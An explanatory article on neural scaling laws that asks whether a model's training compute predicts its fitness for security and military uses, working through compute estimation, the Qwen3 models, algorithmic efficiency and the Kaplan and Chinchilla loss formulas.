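# Neural scaling laws and whether compute predicts a model's fitness for security and military uses

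## The prediction and the steps it rests on

Neural scaling laws are measured relationships between the computation used to train an AI model and the size of the model's prediction errors. Researchers express them as fitted formulas that give an expected error from either the amount of computation or the size of the model and the amount of its training data. The formulas interest people outside the laboratory because developers can estimate the computation before training starts. If people could also judge from that estimate what the finished model is good for, they would know months early, without testing it.

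Suppose an evaluator at a defence ministry must judge whether a language model is fit to read the alerts that a military network produces overnight and pick out those that an analyst must see at once. She knows only that the model's training took 10^25 FLOP.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication, and 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100, an older chip for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week, or about 1,000 of them a year. The figure measures only the amount of arithmetic, so the evaluator has to infer anything about networks, alerts or armies.

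### What the number measures

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. To write an answer, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them.

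Training repeatedly corrects a model's predictions. Given a passage of text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training software compares these with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Training compute is the total number of operations performed during this process. It differs from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

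Loss is the measure of how well the training has gone. For each token the model pays a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p was one half, the penalty is 0.69; if p was one quarter, it is 1.39; a model that was certain and right pays nothing. The loss is the average over N tokens of text that the model has not seen before:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

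A lower loss is better. The loss is an average over every kind of token, so a comma in a recipe counts as much as the one digit a calculation depends on.

Developers train models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses broad data and is usually the largest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is all later training. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset (such as radiological images), and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones.

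A trained model also uses computation each time it works on a task, and increasing this inference compute has become a separate way to improve performance. "Reasoning" systems write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation per answer but gives better results in mathematics, coding and science. The evaluator's figure of 10^25 doesn't include inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that policymakers who ignore inference compute risk underestimating a model's real-world impact.

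### What the evaluator needs to know

The usual way to find out what a model can do is to test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models score above 90 percent on one well-known benchmark of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Such scores need careful interpretation because the questions may have been in a model's training data.

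Fitness for use, by contrast, means evidence that a system does a stated job, in stated conditions, with an acceptable rate and kind of failure. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) point to the practice of safety-critical and defence engineering, where assessors judge a system against a narrow, falsifiable claim. For the overnight alerts, such a claim might be that, on this network's own logs, the system passes on at least 995 of every 1,000 genuine intrusions and raises no more than 40 false alarms a night (the figures are invented). A trial could disprove that claim, but not one as vague as "the model is strong in cybersecurity".

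Fitness depends on the kind of failure as well as the rate. A false alarm takes up ten minutes of an analyst's time, whereas the ministry may lose its network after a missed intrusion, and a single accuracy figure would not distinguish between the two. Fitness also has requirements that a model could fail to meet even with perfect test scores. Khlaaf and colleagues stress traceability, a documented record of everything that went into a system during its development, because without one a military buyer cannot rule out that somebody has tampered with the data.

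The 10^25 FLOP were used to train a model, which is only one part of the system the ministry would install. The system also includes the model's filters, its access to the logs, the screen that shows the alerts, and in practice the tired person who reads them.

### Four steps from compute to the job

An evaluator who uses compute to predict whether a model is fit for a security or military use has to make four inferences, each based on the result of the one before.

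1. From compute to loss. She assumes that 10^25 FLOP brought the loss down to about the level a scaling law gives. That holds if the developer divided the compute sensibly between parameters and data, and used methods close to those behind the formula.
2. From loss to benchmark score. She assumes that a model with fewer prediction errors on average also answers more test questions correctly. But a benchmark counts finished answers, and an answer may hang on a handful of tokens that barely move the average. Researchers also dispute whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow.
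3. From the general score to the special field. She assumes that a model which does well on exam questions will do well on network logs. Logs are an odd kind of text, and organisations keep most of theirs private, so the training data may have held few that resemble hers.
4. From a score in the field to dependable use. She assumes that results on a tidy, labelled set of old logs will hold on a live network, with new software, gaps in the data, and an opponent who changes his behaviour to avoid notice.

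Heim and Koessler describe a similar chain, in which training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they conclude that compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk". The chain from compute to fitness for use has one more step, and its last step is more demanding.

Correlation can weaken quickly along a chain, even when each link is strong. If every link is linear and depends only on the link before it, the correlations multiply, so four links of 0.9 each give 0.66 from end to end. Compute would then account for about 43 percent of the variation in the final result. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the real links may not fit those assumptions and nobody has measured all four for the alert job. Even a strong correlation from end to end would only help the evaluator judge which of two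 models is probably better, but she needs to know whether the better one is good enough.

Hospitals face the same problem when they hire a doctor. A candidate who has studied for ten thousand hours usually remembers the textbooks well. Good recall helps in the licensing exam, though the exam also tests whether candidates can apply what they remember. A licensed doctor is not necessarily an anaesthetist, and a candidate with top marks in the written anaesthesia paper may still struggle to treat a bleeding patient at four in the morning with half the notes missing. Hospitals look at grades because each success makes the next more likely, and they supervise new doctors because it doesn't guarantee the next.

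AI systems have shown this pattern in medicine. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found that leading systems pass professional licensing exams and, in some simulated settings, diagnose more accurately than physicians. The same systems lacked the reliability and consistency that work in a real clinic requires. Tests before deployment often overstate how useful a system will be because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks, a problem the reviewers call the "evaluation gap." Newer models may have narrowed this gap in medicine, but an evaluator would still have to measure it for her own job, since she can't infer its size from the exam result or the compute figure.

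### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that "compute predicts capability" may mean any of three things:

- across many general models, more compute goes with more ability on average;
- a model's compute foretells how well that model will do one particular task;
- a model's compute shows that it is fit for a particular use.

The evidence for these steps is very uneven. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) summarise it best in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim also co-wrote. They find a strong correlation between pretraining compute and loss in data on 231 language models, where larger training runs reached lower losses. Compute correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, though they consider the correlation good enough to predict scores on existing benchmarks. They do not consider compute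 a reliable predictor of performance on an individual task.

The claim about averages has decent support, but the claim about one ability of one model already goes beyond that evidence, partly for a statistical reason. A trend across models whose compute differs a millionfold can be real and still fail to distinguish two models whose compute differs by a factor of two, and the models on a buyer's shortlist are likely to be closer to a factor of two apart.

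Post-training further weakens the link between compute and ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 percent of the pretraining compute. The ability an evaluator cares about may therefore change a lot while total compute barely changes. Two models trained with 10^25 FLOP could differ as much as one would expect of models trained with 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

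Erben and colleagues note that developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. A recent model trained with 10^25 FLOP is therefore probably more capable than one trained with the same amount a few years earlier. An evaluator who knows only the total compute, without the year or the training method, cannot correct for this.

The three claims need different kinds of evidence. A chart of many models is the right way to examine the claim about averages. Supporting the claim about one ability would require forecasting a named model's score on a named task and then checking the forecast. The claim about fitness requires a trial of the complete system on the ministry's network. Without one, the evaluator has no measured rate of missed intrusions to compare with the rate she can accept. A high compute figure may still be a fair reason to spend time on such a trial.

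People understandably slide from one claim to the next, since compute is the cheapest measure and the first available. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced AI, lists three indicators of capability in rising order of accuracy and cost: training compute, benchmark results, and tests for specific dangerous capabilities. Tests of fitness for a particular job would cost even more, because someone has to design new ones for each job and each place of use.

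Whether compute predicts a model's fitness for security and military uses is disputed largely because officials can learn a model's compute before the model exists, and some governments have attached legal duties to it. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, while Khlaaf and colleagues hold that such rules "falsely correlate" compute with capability. Gupta and Reddie (2026) object in *The LLM Mirage* that small systems built for one military task can be dangerous despite using very little compute.

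## Counting the compute that went into a model

The evaluator at the defence ministry knew that her model had taken 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers publish this figure for some models, and outsiders estimate it for the rest, either by counting the operations that the model's design requires or by working back from the chips used and how long they ran. The research organisation Epoch AI uses both methods for its database of AI models and explains them in *Estimation*. It prefers to count operations when it can, because the other method usually requires guessing how busy the chips were.

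### Counting the operations

Most of a language model's parameters are weights, numbers that set how strongly one value inside the network affects another. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, so each weight takes two operations. A layer that takes in 1,000 values and puts out 1,000 has a million weights, so it needs about two million operations per token. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token for the forward pass, the computation that gets from a token to a prediction.

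Correcting the model costs twice as much. The training software works backwards from the error, layer by layer, and makes two calculations at each layer. One finds how the error would change if the layer's weights changed, which shows how to adjust them. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the software needs in order to correct the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts each calculation at roughly the cost of a forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. The adjustment itself adds little, because the software pools the corrections from many tokens and applies them together. The total is

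C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. A text that the developer uses twice counts twice.

The formula is approximate because it leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which grow with the length of the passage. It also counts the parameters in the table that turns tokens into numbers, although the program looks these up without any arithmetic. Epoch AI's worked example is the original transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models. Counting the operations in every layer gives about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula, with 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives about 9.5 × 10^18, roughly a third more. The lookup table held almost 30 percent of that model's parameters. It usually holds a smaller share in large modern models, so the formula is more accurate for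 them.

### Counting the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that chips reach during training. Chips spend much of a large training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical utilisation. A run of 10^25 FLOP that would take a thousand A100 chips a year at their rated speed therefore needs 2,000 to 3,300 chips to finish in the same time.

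OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Epoch AI multiplied these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Reported utilisation ranges from 25 percent for GPT-3 to 56.5 percent for Google's LaMDA. In its study of what drives the growth of training compute, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. The number format also matters, since chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. The developers of one medical model did not report the format, and that uncertainty alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

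Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by their margin of error at 90 percent confidence. A "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. If the evaluator's figure of 10^25 were also speculative, the true value could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26.

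When Epoch AI knows too little for either method, it sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using the compute that went into other models with similar scores. It warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmarks. Using one to predict the model's score would be circular, because the estimate already depends on how the model scored.

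### Two Qwen3 models

Alibaba's Qwen3 models make a good test case because the developers published the numbers used in the formula. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes six "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, and two "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some. Alibaba trained all eight on about 36 trillion tokens.

In the mixture-of-experts models, many of the layers hold 128 blocks of parameters called experts, and the model selects 8 of them for each token. The parameters in the other 120 are neither used nor corrected for that token, so they add no operations. N in the formula should therefore be the number of active parameters per token. All the experts still get trained over trillions of tokens, because different tokens go to different experts.

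Yang and colleagues report that the 30-billion-parameter model has 3 billion active parameters. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* allows a more precise figure, because its 2026 experiments converted this model into a dense one as wide as eight experts, with 3.3 billion parameters. The compute estimates below use the formula 6ND.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
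|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3.3 billion | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 4.8 × 10^24 |

The 30-billion-parameter model is almost four times the size of the 8-billion one but took only about 40 percent as much compute to train. Using its total parameter count in the formula would give 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times too much, and would rank the two models in the wrong order.

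Yang and colleagues scored both pretrained models on the same 15 benchmarks. The 30-billion-parameter model took less compute to train but scored higher on 13 of them, losing narrowly on one set of graduate-level science questions and one set of mathematics problems. The team, the tokens and the tests were the same, so the difference most likely comes from the design. The idle parameters add to what the model can store, though the user's computer has to keep all 30 billion in memory. A defence benchmark also compares these two models, and a buyer judging by training compute would again expect the 8-billion-parameter model to win.

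### What the figure leaves out

After pretraining, the developers trained these two models further by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". The student can learn to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible token, which carry more information than the single next token it sees in ordinary training. The teachers were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which took about seven to ten times as much compute to pretrain as the 30-billion-parameter student. The student's figure of 7.1 × 10^23 does not include the teachers' compute.

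Yang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with distillation from a teacher model. Both started from the same partly trained copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0 percent on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 hours of chip time. Distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours. If the chips were A100s running at their rated speed, distillation used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly a thousandth of the pretraining compute, so the model gained 19 points with almost no change in its total compute.

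In an older example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would not correct the figure, because one teacher can train many students and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. A teacher's compute also does not show how much a student learns from it. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation during pretraining worked even when the teacher was weaker than the student. In a test with 300 billion tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than a teacher with 8 billion did.

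Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by other models, raises the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues used their older Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code for the Qwen3 training data. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2 operations per parameter per token. Generating one trillion of those tokens with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 would have taken about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the 30-billion-parameter model.

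Reinforcement learning counts toward total training compute, but it is hard for outsiders to measure. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and the developer may use only some of them to update the model, so the number of training tokens is not enough to work out the number of operations. This mattered little until recently, because most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers began training "reasoning" models in late 2024, and one estimate that Epoch AI cites has compute for this kind of post-training growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon make up a significant share of the total.

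A figure for training compute cannot include inference compute, because the user decides how many tokens to generate. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 80.4 percent on a mathematics competition with long reasoning switched on and 32.8 percent without it.

### Frontier models of 2025 and 2026

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter and token counts, so outsiders cannot repeat the Qwen3 calculation for them and have to work from prices, press reports and passing remarks. One such remark concerns GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early in 2025. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that the team had been aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters because no single one had enough compute. His remark, recorded on a page of notes titled *GPT 4.5*, describes the team's goal but does not give the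 total compute used.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Each earlier generation had used around 100 times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pretraining would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning techniques that made post-training more cost-effective, so that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments than competitive pressure allowed.

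The evidence for this is indirect because Epoch AI had no access to OpenAI's records, and Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark. Still, it seems likely that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, and it beat that model on many useful tasks, including coding. This is a problem for anyone who ranks models by compute. The largest training runs also no longer reliably produced the best models. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year.

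The usual figure leaves out the many experiments that developers run before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports suggesting that these experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. With them included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. In September 2025, about a year before OpenAI released GPT-6, Epoch AI forecast that training compute would grow again, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-4.5. Because that forecast predates the release, it can't replace a disclosed total.

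### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

GPT-5 did more with less through algorithmic efficiency, the saving in training compute that comes from better techniques and data. If new methods match an old model with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is 3. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this gain, which equals the compute the old methods would have needed to do as well.

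Efficiency gains compound quickly. Suppose a model reached some level of ability with 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, developers two years later need 10^25 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, to reach the same level. If it improves sixfold a year, they need 10^25 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If they use the full 10^25 FLOP again, their effective compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the first case and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the second.

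Whether training methods are assumed to become three or six times more efficient each year can reverse a ranking. For example, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and a hypothetical model was trained with 10^25 FLOP two years earlier. At a threefold yearly gain, matching the Qwen3 run with the older methods would take 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the older model should still be ahead. At a sixfold gain, it would take 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Qwen3 model should be ahead.

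Published estimates do not settle how fast better algorithms increase effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a scaling law that allows for improvement over time to models from 2012 to 2023. It found that better pretraining alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability and got higher but broadly consistent estimates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the total from individual inventions and reached 2.1-fold a year.

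Estimates that include post-training are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit research institute MIRI, drew a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that needed the least compute for their level of capability, and estimated 16- to 60-fold. Epoch AI's article on software progress reviews pretraining estimates that range from 1.1- to 300-fold. Its author guesses tenfold for all of training, but would expect to give a different guess on a different day.

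| Source | Gain per year | Effective compute of a 10^25 FLOP run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 7 × 10^25 (3 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26) |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10 (2 to 50) | 10^27 (4 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^28) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 2.6 × 10^27 to 3.6 × 10^28 |

The rows measure somewhat different things, but much of the spread comes from poor data. Each estimate needs models with a known compute figure, a known date and a comparable measure of ability, and few models have all three. Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is for users. A gain of several-fold a year is nonetheless plausible, according to Epoch AI's analysis. One of its examples is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that took about as much training compute as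 GPT-3 and does far better on a well-known exam benchmark. The comparison implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

Some of the measured efficiency may come from compute that the count left out. A student model trained on a larger model's outputs looks very efficient because its total omits the compute used for the larger model. Epoch AI's author suspects that better data, including synthetic data and distillation, accounts for most of the gains. He is not certain, since some studies tried to exclude student models and still found fast progress.

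Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that a decade of efficiency gains has helped small models much less than large ones. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. When they extended this pattern to the training runs of 2023, the move to transformers and a better division of compute between parameters and data accounted for most of the decade's gains. Both changes help mainly in large runs. They estimate the decade's total gain at less than 100-fold at small scale and several thousand-fold at the largest. This is a large extrapolation, since their biggest model had 29 million parameters. If it holds, an evaluator who applies a yearly gain from frontier models to a small model for reading network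 alerts will overrate that model.

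## Predicting loss from compute

The evaluator first infers a model's loss from its 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Developers make the same inference before a large training run, because they can usually afford only one attempt. They train many small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the amount of compute they have. This is the easiest of the evaluator's four inferences to check, because developers can compare the forecast with the actual loss after the large run.

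The curve relating loss to compute is usually a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss, meaning the loss above the lowest that any model could reach. In an invented example, models trained with 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP have avoidable losses of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45. Each tenfold increase removes a quarter of the avoidable loss, so the forecast for 10^21 FLOP is 0.34. If avoidable loss is plotted against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie on a straight line. Researchers must estimate the lowest possible loss because they cannot observe it, and the forecast is right only if the line stays straight beyond the last point.

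### The first scaling laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured how errors fall as the amount of training data grows. They took random portions of large training sets, starting with about 0.1 percent of the data and roughly doubling the portion each time. For each portion, they searched for the model size that did best on separate test data. The experiments covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and took about 50 years of chip time.

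Errors followed a power law in all four fields, but a much flatter one than theory had suggested. Most theoretical work gave an exponent of −0.5 or −1, but the measured exponents ranged from −0.07 to −0.35. For translation from German to English, the exponent was about −0.13. At that rate, halving the errors takes around 225 times as much data, while an exponent of −0.5 would take only four times as much. Hestness and colleagues could not derive their exponents from theory, so researchers had to measure the exponent for each new field.

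*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, a 2019 paper, objected that such studies showed that a power law existed but gave no way to predict the error of a specified model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied formulas for language models. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. For models of the best size for their compute, with enough data, the loss followed

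L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C₀ is a fitted constant. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89. The pattern held while compute grew about a hundred-million-fold. The shape of the network hardly mattered: a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. That is good news for an outsider, who rarely knows such details.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on just 300 billion tokens.

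"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledges that its formulas must eventually fail. The compute formula has no floor, so its predicted loss falls towards zero, even though nobody can predict every next word of a text. The paper also recommends increasing data so slowly as compute grows that the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. It estimates that the two formulas cross at about 10^12 parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The paper describes that point as many orders of magnitude away, but the evaluator's model has already passed it.

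### The Chinchilla formula

DeepMind's researchers returned to the question of the budget two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

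in which E, A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the results. E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable: after "the visitor's name was", even a perfect model could only spread its bets. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite network, which remains even after perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on a finite amount of text. Enlarging the model does nothing about the penalty for too little text, and more text does nothing about the penalty for a small model.

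Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for several different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each, giving larger models fewer tokens to keep the total the same. For each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones are trained on too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley and drew a line through the lowest points of the nine parabolas. (*Ambiguous Fits*, a 2026 study of how researchers estimate scaling laws, cites work from the same year on systematic biases in these parabolas.) Third, Hoffmann's team fitted the formula itself to all the runs and calculated the best division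 from it.

The calculation is short. By the 6ND rule, a developer who has chosen C and N can afford D = C/(6N) tokens. Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the penalty for size falls and the penalty for data rises. The loss is lowest where a slight increase in N lowers the one by exactly as much as it raises the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

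αA/N^α = βB/D^β

and solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

with a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

If α and β are equal, a and b are both 0.5, and a tenfold increase in compute should go toward a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The three methods gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for a, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.73.

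Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at full size. DeepMind had earlier spent 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They estimated that the best model for that budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large, varied collection of text, and it scored 67.6 percent on a benchmark of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. The team warned that Chinchilla might have seen some of the test text, since it had trained on four times as much data. These were their only two comparable runs at that scale, so the test is better evidence for how they divided compute between model size and data than for the exact curve.

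### Mistakes in the fit

The constants DeepMind published for its loss formula were wrong. To check them, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered the size, compute and loss of 240 models from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts. They fitted the same formula to these data and got different values.

| Constant | Original fit | Re-fit | Standard error of the re-fit |
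|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

Besiroglu and colleagues were suspicious of DeepMind's confidence interval for the exponent a, which ran from 0.454 to 0.455. An estimate that precise would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. The interval was too narrow because the fitting program mistakenly averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and so stopped before it reached the best fit. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded the fitted value of β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

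The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The re-fitted constants give a best ratio of about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and supports the practical advice. But the advice is uncertain for large runs, because at 10^26 FLOP the re-fitted curve is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

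### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

DeepMind and OpenAI had given developers very different advice from similar experiments. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result with small models and then changed one part of the method at a time. They used more than 900 training runs. The exponent a, which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute, fell at each step:

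| Method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the operations in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate towards the end of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, at a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues got 0.88 from their raw measurements. They reached 0.73 by correcting for part of the problem with training settings.)

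The last layer turns the network's internal values into a probability for every possible token. OpenAI left this layer out when it counted compute, which understated the total by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest. OpenAI also began training every model with a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate, the size of each correction to the parameters, rises from near zero. Small models had to train for longer than they otherwise should have to complete the warm-up, so small compute budgets seemed to require a lot of data. The batch size, the amount of text processed before each correction, was also the same for all models, which left time for only a few hundred corrections at small budgets.

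Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed OpenAI's error to not lowering the learning rate in time for the end of each run. Porian and colleagues found that lowering it in time reduces the loss but barely changes the best model size.

A curve can fit its data closely and still have the wrong slope. OpenAI's points all lay close to a straight line, but the errors were largest for small models and shrank steadily as the models grew, which skewed the slope. Porian and colleagues tested their own curve on a run larger than any used to fit it. They trained a model with 901 million parameters on about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, three times their largest earlier budget, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. The curves from their badly tuned experiments extrapolated poorly.

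### Loss at three budgets

The re-fitted constants give a = 0.513, b = 0.487 and G = 0.120. For a budget of 10^22 FLOP, C/6 is 1.67 × 10^21. Raising this to the power 0.513 and multiplying by G gives about 9 billion parameters, and dividing 1.67 × 10^21 by the parameter count gives 184 billion tokens. The penalty for size is 0.166 and the penalty for data is 0.158. Adding both to the floor of 1.817 gives a loss of 2.141. These calculations use unrounded values.

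| Training compute (FLOP) | Best N | Best D | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 0.166 | 0.158 | 2.141 |
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 566 billion | 0.110 | 0.105 | 2.032 |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.74 trillion | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.960 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.109 and the next by 0.072. A further increase to 10^25 FLOP, the evaluator's figure, would lower it by 0.048, to 1.912. Every tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, so each gain is about a third smaller than the one before and takes ten times as much compute.

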